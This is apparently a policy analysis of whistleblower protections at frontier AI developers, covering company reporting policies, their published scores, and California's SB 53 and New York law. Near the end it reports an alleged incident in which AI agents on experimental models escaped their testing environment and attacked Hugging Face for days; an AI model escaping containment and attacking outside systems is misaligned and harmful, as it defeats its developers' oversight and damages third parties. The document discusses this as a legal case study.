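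Other routes can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. A regulator may agree that a release is dangerous but have no power to stop it if it is legal. A board may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, but he was back within days and most of its members left. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the signatories without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defence" in the NZ Herald report, and warned that fear of retribution would shut it down. The principle could also improve internal channels, because managers have a reason to answer a report if they know that ignoring it may lead to newspaper coverage.

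Companies can object that the principle puts their trade secrets at risk. Gantt, a Harvard law student who favours stronger protection, counts this among the significant trade-offs that legislators must make. The letter could be more careful here, because its third principle protects trade secrets outright, while under the fourth people need only avoid unnecessary disclosure. In most cases that would be enough, since an engineer can reveal that the company skipped a test without revealing how it trained the model. But sometimes the evidence is itself a trade secret, as when the only way to show that a safeguard fails is to explain how it works. It is then much better to tell a regulator or an expert body than the public, and the letter's second principle would provide a way to do so.

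Security is a more serious worry. A warning that includes a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon also gives readers instructions, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. A company can at least sue over a stolen trade secret. The signatories again rely on the word "unnecessarily", which leaves the decision to someone already convinced that the public must know. A firm exclusion would be safer. A company could accept the fourth principle and still forbid publishing model weights or working methods of misuse, however badly the other routes had failed. The public would lose little, because people can press a company to fix a danger without knowing how to reproduce it.

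Another problem is that the decision is left to one person. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Someone who believes that could see almost any new model as an emergency, even if a colleague with a much lower estimate looked at the same test results and considered the release ordinary. The signatories reply that concerns should go through the anonymous process first, so that a board, a regulator and independent experts would see the evidence.

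That reply works only if "failed" has a clear meaning, and the letter does not define it. Independent experts might study the evidence and conclude that the danger is small, while the employee still disagrees. If that counts as failure, any employee who loses the argument may publish confidential information. The principle is much narrower and easier to defend if the process fails only when nobody competent examines the evidence in time, or when the company punishes the reporter or hides the facts. A company could write this narrower version into its policy, with a deadline for each stage. European law already sets similar conditions for public disclosure.

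The last objection is that a right to warn could make teams less candid. Researchers write bluntly about their own models because they expect colleagues to keep their comments private. If anyone in the discussion might later publish it, people may put fewer doubts in writing, and product managers may stop inviting safety staff to meetings. Internal investigators would then have less evidence. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and a company can reduce it by handling reports well enough that staff have no grounds to take them outside the company. Fear of the employer also makes staff less candid. The four current OpenAI employees who joined the open letter hid their names because, by Kokotajlo's account in the NZ Herald, they feared retaliation, although the letter contained no confidential information.

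## Company policies from 2024 to 2026, measured against the standard

OpenAI (2024) published its Raising Concerns Policy five months after the public learned of its exit agreements. The three-page policy was the first whistleblowing policy that a frontier developer had made public. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had replaced it with a much longer one and Anthropic had published a partial policy. Most other developers still kept theirs private.

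### OpenAI's first policy

The 2024 policy allowed officers, employees and "extended workers", such as contractors, to report a breach of any law or company policy, including policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. They could report to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) says on its website that the hotline dates from April 2024, the month before the exit agreements became public.

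OpenAI forbade retaliation, even if a concern proved unfounded, and told staff they could report to any agency that enforces the law. It also forbade staff from trying to identify anonymous users of its hotline. The chief executive of Barclays had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower at his own bank.

OpenAI's policy was weakest for people worried about dangerous conduct that broke no rule. The company would investigate alleged misconduct, and some categories of report went to the board's audit committee. But concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject. If a tester thought a lawful release was too dangerous, OpenAI might have referred the concern to the people planning the release.

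OpenAI set no deadlines and offered no appeal. People who gave their names when reporting "may be provided with feedback", case by case. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the whistleblower sued.

### The July 2025 scores

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored the whistleblowing policies of seven developers. It gave each policy 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, in five groups:

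- **Reporting channels:** who has protection, how easily they can find the policy, information about outside authorities, several ways to report, anonymous two-way messages, a channel run by an outside firm, a separate route for reports about executives, and a broad but clear scope.
- **Protection:** confidentiality, protection for going to the press when other routes fail, a list of forbidden reprisals, 12 months of monitoring after a case closes, exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, a good-faith standard, and protection for the people who handle reports.
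- **Investigation:** an impartial recipient, acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months, qualified and independent investigators, and a right of appeal.
- **Governance:** measures of effectiveness, rules on keeping and deleting data, secure records, training, and independent certification.
- **AI safety:** protection for reporting broken safety commitments, for reporting to AI safety bodies, for exposing deception of evaluators, regulators or the public, and for reporting poor risk management or security.

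The institute also scored ISO 37002 as a "gold standard". It averaged the marks within each group and then averaged the groups.

| | ISO 37002 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 9.5 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Protection | 8.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Investigation | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Governance | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
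| AI safety | n/a | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| **Overall** | **8.35** | **3.56** | **2.44** | **2.44** | **2.32** | **1.54** |

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, scored 0 throughout.

ISO 37002 has no provisions specific to AI, so its total averages four groups, while each company's averages five. On those four groups alone, OpenAI would score 3.4, Meta 3.1, Anthropic 1.9, Google DeepMind 1.8 and xAI 1.4. The companies would still be far from the standard, but their ranking would change.

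The standard itself lost most of its marks on appeals (4), disclosure to the press (3) and independent certification (3). The 10 that the institute gave it for acknowledging reports within seven days looks too generous, because ISO 37002 refers only to avoiding undue delay, according to Speeki. The European whistleblower directive, which the institute also drew on, sets a seven-day limit.

For companies that had not published a policy, the Future of Life Institute relied on codes of conduct, safety frameworks and answers to its own survey. It gave a 0 where it had no information, according to its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A 0 can therefore mean that a protection does not exist or that nobody outside the company has seen it. Anthropic's total in July 2025 may have been low mainly because the scorers had little to read.

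The survey could also raise the score of a company with a poor system. In the answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published that July, xAI reported that its human resources department ran the system, that investigations needed management's approval, and that the system did not accept anonymous reports and protected only current employees. But xAI also ticked boxes for covering credible safety concerns and misleading statements about AI. It therefore came top in the AI safety group, which supplied more than half of its total score.

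### The campaign for publication

In the same month the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Koch's organisation, launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 35 signatories joined, among them former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, grades companies on openness alone, whatever the quality of their systems:

- At level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy, perhaps with a hotline number and a general promise not to retaliate.
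- At level 1, it publishes the full policy, including who has protection, how investigations work and how long they take.
- At level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, what came of them, complaints of retaliation, and the share of reporters who later left.

AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least level 1. It argues that policies contain no trade secrets and that companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

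AIWI's strongest argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that many insiders it interviewed or surveyed anonymously did not know about or understand their employer's system. One wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider described a company where managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. AIWI does not state how many people it asked, so this evidence is anecdotal. Still, employees can read a public policy without anyone knowing.

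Companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, because people deciding whether to join xAI have an obvious interest in the policy, and OpenAI has published its own policy even though it applies only to people who work for OpenAI. In answers the institute published in November 2025, Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, which it did the next month. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. In 2026 Meta similarly said that its code of conduct summarises a policy available to all its personnel. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

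One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Koch declined to name it because he still hoped to work with it.

According to Transformer, executives also fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. This may be a reason to write careful rules about trade secrets, but not to keep the rules secret. Publishing them does take lawyers' time and reveals little about whether staff trust the channel, which is a better argument against it. But the expense is trivial for companies of this size, and a published policy at least lets applicants check whether protection ends on the day they leave.

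### Anthropic's partial policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company with being the first to publish a whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator.

Anthropic's policy lets employees and board members report suspected breaches of the RSP. AIWI reads it as probably covering research partners and outside evaluators too. Other misconduct, including breaches of the law, falls under a separate, unpublished internal policy. In February 2026 Anthropic added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal option should help employees who have noticed a problem but are not ready to accuse anyone.

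Anthropic at first directed reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concerned that officer. The officer puts the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* into practice and approves decisions to develop or release models under it, so many reports would have been about the officer's own work. The July 2026 version of the policy reduces this conflict of interest. Staff can choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct. The section that sets out these rules has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

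Anthropic promises to investigate reports "promptly", correct any breaches it confirms and keep a record. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that investigators did not uphold. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify the board promptly and may inform the public. The policy sets no time limit more specific than "promptly". The institute's scorers found no deadline for acknowledging a report or giving feedback, and no right of appeal, but they gave the policy full marks for explaining how to reach outside authorities.

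The RSP prohibits any non-disparagement clause that stops current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clause exists. OpenAI's 2024 release imposed both restrictions.

The engineer who found the outdated test could easily use Anthropic's policy, since she is alleging a breach of a safety policy, but a colleague who thinks a release is too dangerous even though it complies with the RSP could not. Anthropic offers that colleague two other internal routes, a forum for general safety concerns and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, but its website doesn't describe either in detail.

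### OpenAI's second policy

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. The new policy covers employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires the company to include them. The policy would not protect an American in Kokotajlo's position after they resigned.

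OpenAI still divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering health and safety in the workplace. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include departures from the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's safety policy), gaps in red-teaming and weak safeguards against known misuse. The tester who objects to a dangerous but legal release therefore has a recognised way to report the concern and a promise of no retaliation, which the 2024 policy did not clearly provide.

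OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. The reporter should get an update within 30 days. The investigator agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and OpenAI may inform the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. After some kinds of case, including complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask about reprisals. This check would miss retaliation that happens later, such as in the next annual performance review.

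OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussions, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, it can close the matter. Otherwise, it can refer the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

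The two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review is over but sets no deadline. This could matter a great deal to the engineer with nine days until the release. A breach of OpenAI's AI policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional, and she had no way to know whether her manager meant to mislead anyone. If Compliance treated her report as a safety concern, it should still have found in her favour, since the executives did not know the test was out of date, but possibly not until after the release.

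For pure disagreements about risk, it is sensible to ask who decided and what they knew, because Compliance staff cannot judge a biology test. But well-informed executives can still make a reckless decision, and the review would not catch it.

OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company, and names the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General among others. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and only the European appendix mentions that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. The policy gives no right of appeal.

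The new section on confidentiality omits the 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI now states that it has no access to the hotline's metadata (the technical traces that a message leaves). That helps, but a manager can often guess from the content who wrote a report, and the old rule barred managers from trying.

AIWI assessed both versions. It had found seven main problems with the 2024 policy:

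- the legal team's control of the system;
- no independent oversight;
- no monitoring of results;
- no commitment to keep reporters informed;
- doubt about whether staff could enforce the promises in court;
- confusion about which reports would lead to an investigation;
- no rules on who could learn a reporter's identity.

AIWI sent these findings to OpenAI, which replied that it was already revising the policy, so AIWI's influence on the result is unclear. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive policy any frontier developer had published. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety and the deadlines, but did not mention that the deadlines cover only misconduct.

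AIWI still objected that Compliance might not be independent of executives, that only the European appendix requires OpenAI to get a reporter's consent before sharing their identity, and that OpenAI publishes nothing about how well the system works. It also listed several duties under California's new AI law that the policy leaves out, including monthly updates to reporters.

AIWI's most important remaining objection is that an American employee with an at-will contract may be unable to sue if a company breaks a promise in its policy. AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see a lawyer before they report internally. According to research it cites by Kohn and others, over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That figure may overstate the danger of internal reporting, because most people report internally first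 and an employer cannot punish a report it never hears about. The advice is still sound, because an hour with a lawyer costs little compared with losing several years of unvested shares.

### The other developers

The other large developers had published less by the time of the institute's July 2026 index:

- **Google DeepMind** had no public policy of its own. Google's code of conduct names reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce.
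- **Meta** had a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders could not read. It was also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers, anonymously if staff wished. Those reports would all reach the Chief AI Officer, among others, which is a poor arrangement for anyone whose report concerns that officer.
- **xAI**, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, had published no policy. It has stated that employees can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies, which would leave out most concerns about a model still in training.
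- **Mistral**, the French developer, stated that it had a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but had not published the policy.
- **Microsoft** was not among the companies the institute scored. Its AI safety framework sends staff to the company's existing channels, and the institute names it among large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Outsiders could learn about AI safety from such figures only if Microsoft counted those reports separately.

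### Why the scores rose

The institute repeated its scoring twice.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

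Much of the rise in scores between July and November 2025 probably came from how companies documented their policies rather than from changes to them. Google DeepMind's score more than tripled and Anthropic's nearly doubled, although neither had published a policy in between; both had now answered the survey. OpenAI's score rose by more than a point while its 2024 policy stayed the same.

Companies got higher marks for protecting disclosures to the press when they described their policies than when they published them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave every company 0. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the institute that they broadly protected people who go outside the company, and all three got 10. OpenAI had added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies, and that policy did not mention journalists. In July 2026 the institute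 scored Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's new one, and Anthropic's mark fell to 0 and OpenAI's to 5. Google DeepMind kept its 10, although outsiders still could not read its policy.

xAI's answers also show the risk of relying on a survey. In July 2025 it reported that investigations needed management's approval and that it did not take anonymous reports. Four months later it gave the opposite answer to both questions, but no longer claimed to cover anything except breaches of the law. Perhaps xAI had rewritten its policy, or perhaps a different person filled in the form.

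Some marks look like mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10, although its new policy lets Compliance exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. That mark is worth a quarter of a point overall, most of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also received 10 for each of its two deadlines, although neither applies to safety concerns. The order of the top three therefore means very little. The gap between those three and xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek is too large for errors like these to explain, though it partly reflects how much each company chose to disclose.

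The institute and AIWI both have reason to emphasise gaps, because the institute urges companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and AIWI runs a campaign for it. AIWI also wants the companies' cooperation, which could lead it to play down the gaps. But readers can check much of their work. The institute publishes every mark and the survey answers, and the reviewers of AIWI's assessment included Vandekerckhove, who led the drafting of ISO 37002. Bias from these interests seems a smaller problem than inconsistent marking.

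The scores also measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges the same limit in its own scores. Meta's policy score more than doubled in the July 2026 round, while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The institute records such cases under a separate heading, so they affect a company's overall safety grade but not its policy score.

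### The missing figures

Only the companies can provide evidence of how their whistleblowing systems work in practice, and they publish almost none. In July 2026 all nine developers in the index scored 0 for measuring the effectiveness of their systems, and none had reached AIWI's level 2. Large companies elsewhere often publish such evidence. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

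Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, during a review of the RSP it informally gave METR, an outside evaluator, some information about use of its reporting system. It has also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows its reporting policy, and the RSP provides for a third party to check its main procedures about once a year. In July 2025 the institute gave Anthropic 7 for measuring effectiveness and 8 for independent certification. It cut both marks to 0 in November and left them there after Anthropic made its promises. The 0 for certification seems harsh, but the 0 for measurement seems fair because Anthropic has not published any results.

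At least two companies should already have the basic numbers, since Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports under the RSP and OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern. The most useful step would be to publish ISO 37002's indicators separately for safety reports, including how many of the reporters had left the company a year later.

Such figures could expose the people who made reports. If a developer received three safety reports in a year and disclosed that one of the people who made them had left, colleagues might work out who it was. The developer could avoid this by combining figures from several years, or by letting an outside evaluator inspect the cases and publish only a conclusion.

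## 2025 and 2026: American law written for AI workers

OpenAI's current policy lets staff report a release that is dangerous but legal, yet an American employee may be unable to sue if the company breaks its promise not to retaliate. In the June 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, Bommasani and colleagues considered whether the law should protect people who report dangers of this kind. They noted that existing whistleblower laws focus mainly on violations of law, and suggested that legislators might cover more, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. They did not recommend a particular rule.

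Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned the report in September 2024, when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm.

### Should the law protect reports of lawful dangers?

The main argument for protecting workers who report hazards that break no rule is that legislators usually act after a danger has become familiar, while a tester may be the first person to see a new one. Such protection also burdens a company much less than a ban, because the company may still release the model as long as it doesn't punish the person who warned about it. The San Francisco Public Press compared California's AI law with federal laws for the aviation, car and railway industries and found that the federal laws already protect workers who report such hazards.

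The main worry is vagueness, since somebody could call almost any release dangerous. A company that cannot predict which complaints the law protects may hesitate to discipline anyone who has ever raised a concern. Vagueness also hurts employees, who have to decide whether to speak before a court has interpreted the law's terms.

A "good faith" standard would not solve this, because it requires only that the reporter be honest. A reasonable belief standard also requires that the evidence support the concern, which makes it better suited to a dispute over test results. Legislators can further reduce the harm from mistaken reports by controlling who receives them. An engineer's mistaken report does the company little harm if it goes to an official who checks it in private. Legislators can therefore address vagueness better by defining the danger carefully than by leaving it out.

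California's law and a federal bill both cover reports of dangers that break no law. California defines these dangers with numerical thresholds, while the federal bill uses the older phrase "substantial and specific danger".

### SB 53: which companies and which dangers

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the law, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliated companies, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

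In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed SB 53's computing threshold, and only OpenAI was a large developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list is almost certainly longer now, since developers keep training bigger models. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February probably made xAI a large developer too, because SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's.

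The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
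- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already public in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

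These numbers make the law look more precise than it is. An engineer can rarely tell whether a failure would hurt 49 people or 51, and the statute does not specify how probable a "material" risk must be. LawAI also points out that the single-incident rule could exclude a model that kills hundreds of people in separate accidents. The definition excludes the risk of a cyberattack that a criminal directs a model to carry out, however much damage it would do, unless the model also escapes someone's control.

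### Who may report what

SB 53 gives employees two different kinds of protection, and much of the confusion about the law comes from mixing them up.

Any employee of a frontier developer may report a violation of SB 53. The protection comes from section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place. What changed in 2026 is that there is now far more to violate. A company breaks the law if, for example:

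- it is a large developer and does not follow its own published safety framework;
- it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk;
- it releases a new model without publishing the required report on it;
- it does not tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

The first item closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had described, at least for large developers, because a release that ignores the company's own safety protocol now breaks the law. The engineer who found that her colleagues had run a safety test on an outdated version of the model could report this to the state. SB 53 does not punish a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, as her manager's may have been, but she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke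 the law.

Only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may report dangers that break no law. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage. A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

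A tester whose job is to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons would almost certainly qualify, and could now warn the government about the model's release even if it broke no law. A product engineer who saw the same results might not qualify. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. It notes that a broad reading would also cover everyone in information security, because they guard the model weights. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading is correct.

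Each developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice on the wall or by giving them an annual notice to sign for. An engineer who signed for a notice can argue that the company itself considered them covered. The company can avoid creating this evidence by posting the notice instead.

Neither route protects outside evaluators or contractors, unless a court decides that a long-term, full-time contractor is really an employee.

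### Permitted recipients, contracts and the anonymous channel

A covered employee who finds a danger that breaks no law may report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or inside the company to a superior or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The Princeton researcher Luskin (2025) argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether the law means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This makes little difference in practice, since the federal Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. It is more troubling that a member of Congress may not count as one. Neither route covers a report to a journalist.

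SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. The equivalent ban in section 1102.5, which other employees have to rely on, does not include the word "contract". With that word, SB 53's ban clearly covers individual confidentiality agreements as well as company-wide policies. Developers also may not sign new contracts that stop covered employees from reporting ordinary violations of law.

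Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. This exception keeps a report about the chief executive from going to the chief executive, a problem that ISO/IEC 42001's guidance does not resolve.

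A month is too long for some reports, however. The engineer with nine days until a release could hear nothing until the model was public. The law also does not forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, and LawAI warns that the pool of suspects will be small if only covered employees can use the channel. Employees may use the channel if they believe their report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose their anonymity and then their job, and have no claim under SB 53.

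### Remedies and what the state does with a report

An employee who sues under SB 53 faces the same burden of proof as under section 1102.5 and can recover legal fees if the claim succeeds.

The most valuable remedy may be an injunction. A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. An order that kept an engineer employed during a long lawsuit could also keep their shares vesting and their visa valid, which a payment years later could not.

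SB 53 is less clear about what money employees can recover. Luskin objects that it does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects long disputes over them. However, its remedies add to those in other California laws, so an employee can also claim damages under the general whistleblower statute. The state penalty for retaliation remains $10,000, while a large developer that breaches the transparency rules, for example by publishing a misleading safety report, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a hundred times as much.

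A protected report may still not lead to any action. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its practices. Either office may pass an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The exemption protects trade secrets and probably the employees who report, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to see whether anyone acted.

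Each year from 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

### Why the legislature narrowed the bill

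SB 53's whistleblower protections were much broader until the bill's last weeks in the legislature. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes protection for any "employee" who reported a "critical risk" or a false statement about how the developer managed one. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Legislators narrowed the wording between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes.

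Nobody has fully explained why the definition was narrowed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The California Assembly's committee analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among the groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended. None of this proves who asked for the narrower definition.

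Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the clearest defence. Gandhi told the newspaper that if the law protected more people, more might use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate concern about their trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned that covering contractors and third parties would cost more, because developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements.

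Protecting trade secrets does not justify limiting SB 53's protections to safety staff. The California law covers reports to officials and managers, not to the press, and the officials can keep those reports confidential. Safety staff also tend to know more secrets than most of the employees the law leaves out. A better argument for the limit is that people who work on these risks will send better-informed reports. That is a reason to give their reports priority, but not to let a company fire a security-minded product engineer for an accurate report.

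SB 53 protects more warnings than some critics say. Any employee may report a broken safety commitment before it harms anyone, and a covered employee may report a danger that has not yet materialised. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predictions of a mass catastrophe, the law protects warnings only after someone has been hurt. It treated the definition of a critical safety incident as the list of what people may report, but the statute uses that definition mainly to decide who is a covered employee. One critic also told the newspaper that covered employees must "demonstrably prove" their prediction, but they need only reasonable cause to believe it.

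The criticism that most staff cannot safely report a lawful danger is correct, and it is the law's most serious fault.

### The first year of SB 53

As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower sections. Employees may have reported confidentially, but the state's first count of such reports is not due until January 2027.

The best-known accusation under the law came from the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the group alleged OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Outsiders could check for the assessments because they should have been public, but only an insider could have known whether OpenAI had carried them out.

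The attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of the law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the site for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment.

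Suppose an engineer had noticed those signs and warned the state. To claim protection for reporting a danger that broke no law, the engineer would have had to be a covered employee and reasonably believe that the escape could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The actual attack may have fallen far short of that harm. The engineer could have claimed protection more easily by reporting that OpenAI had made a false statement. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. An engineer in any job who knew otherwise could have reported this as a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk.

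The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. If a court agrees that reckless testing breaks these general laws, much conduct that now looks dangerous but legal will turn out to be illegal. That could help whistleblowers, because any California employee can report illegal conduct. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI has not yet answered it in court. Even so, the suit gives an employee with a similar concern some basis for believing that a violation has occurred.

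In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The most useful change for whistleblowers would be to replace "covered employee" with "employee or contractor".

### New York, Illinois and the other states

New York protects AI workers better than California in one important respect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general employment law. According to the San Francisco Public Press, that law protects employees who reasonably believe that a practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI says the law also covers contractors, and that significant harm to even one person can be enough to meet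 its standard.

A product engineer in a New York office can therefore have protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, while a colleague in the same job in San Francisco might have none. The New York engineer would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, but would not need to estimate how many people it might kill.

Illinois also has a general statute with the danger test, so AI workers there do not have to wait for an AI-specific law. Colorado has legislated on harm from automated decisions, and Gitau and colleagues count it with California, New York and Illinois among the states moving faster than Congress on AI. In many other states, AI workers have little beyond general rules that protect only reports of illegal acts, so whether a company's testers can safely raise concerns can depend on where their office is.

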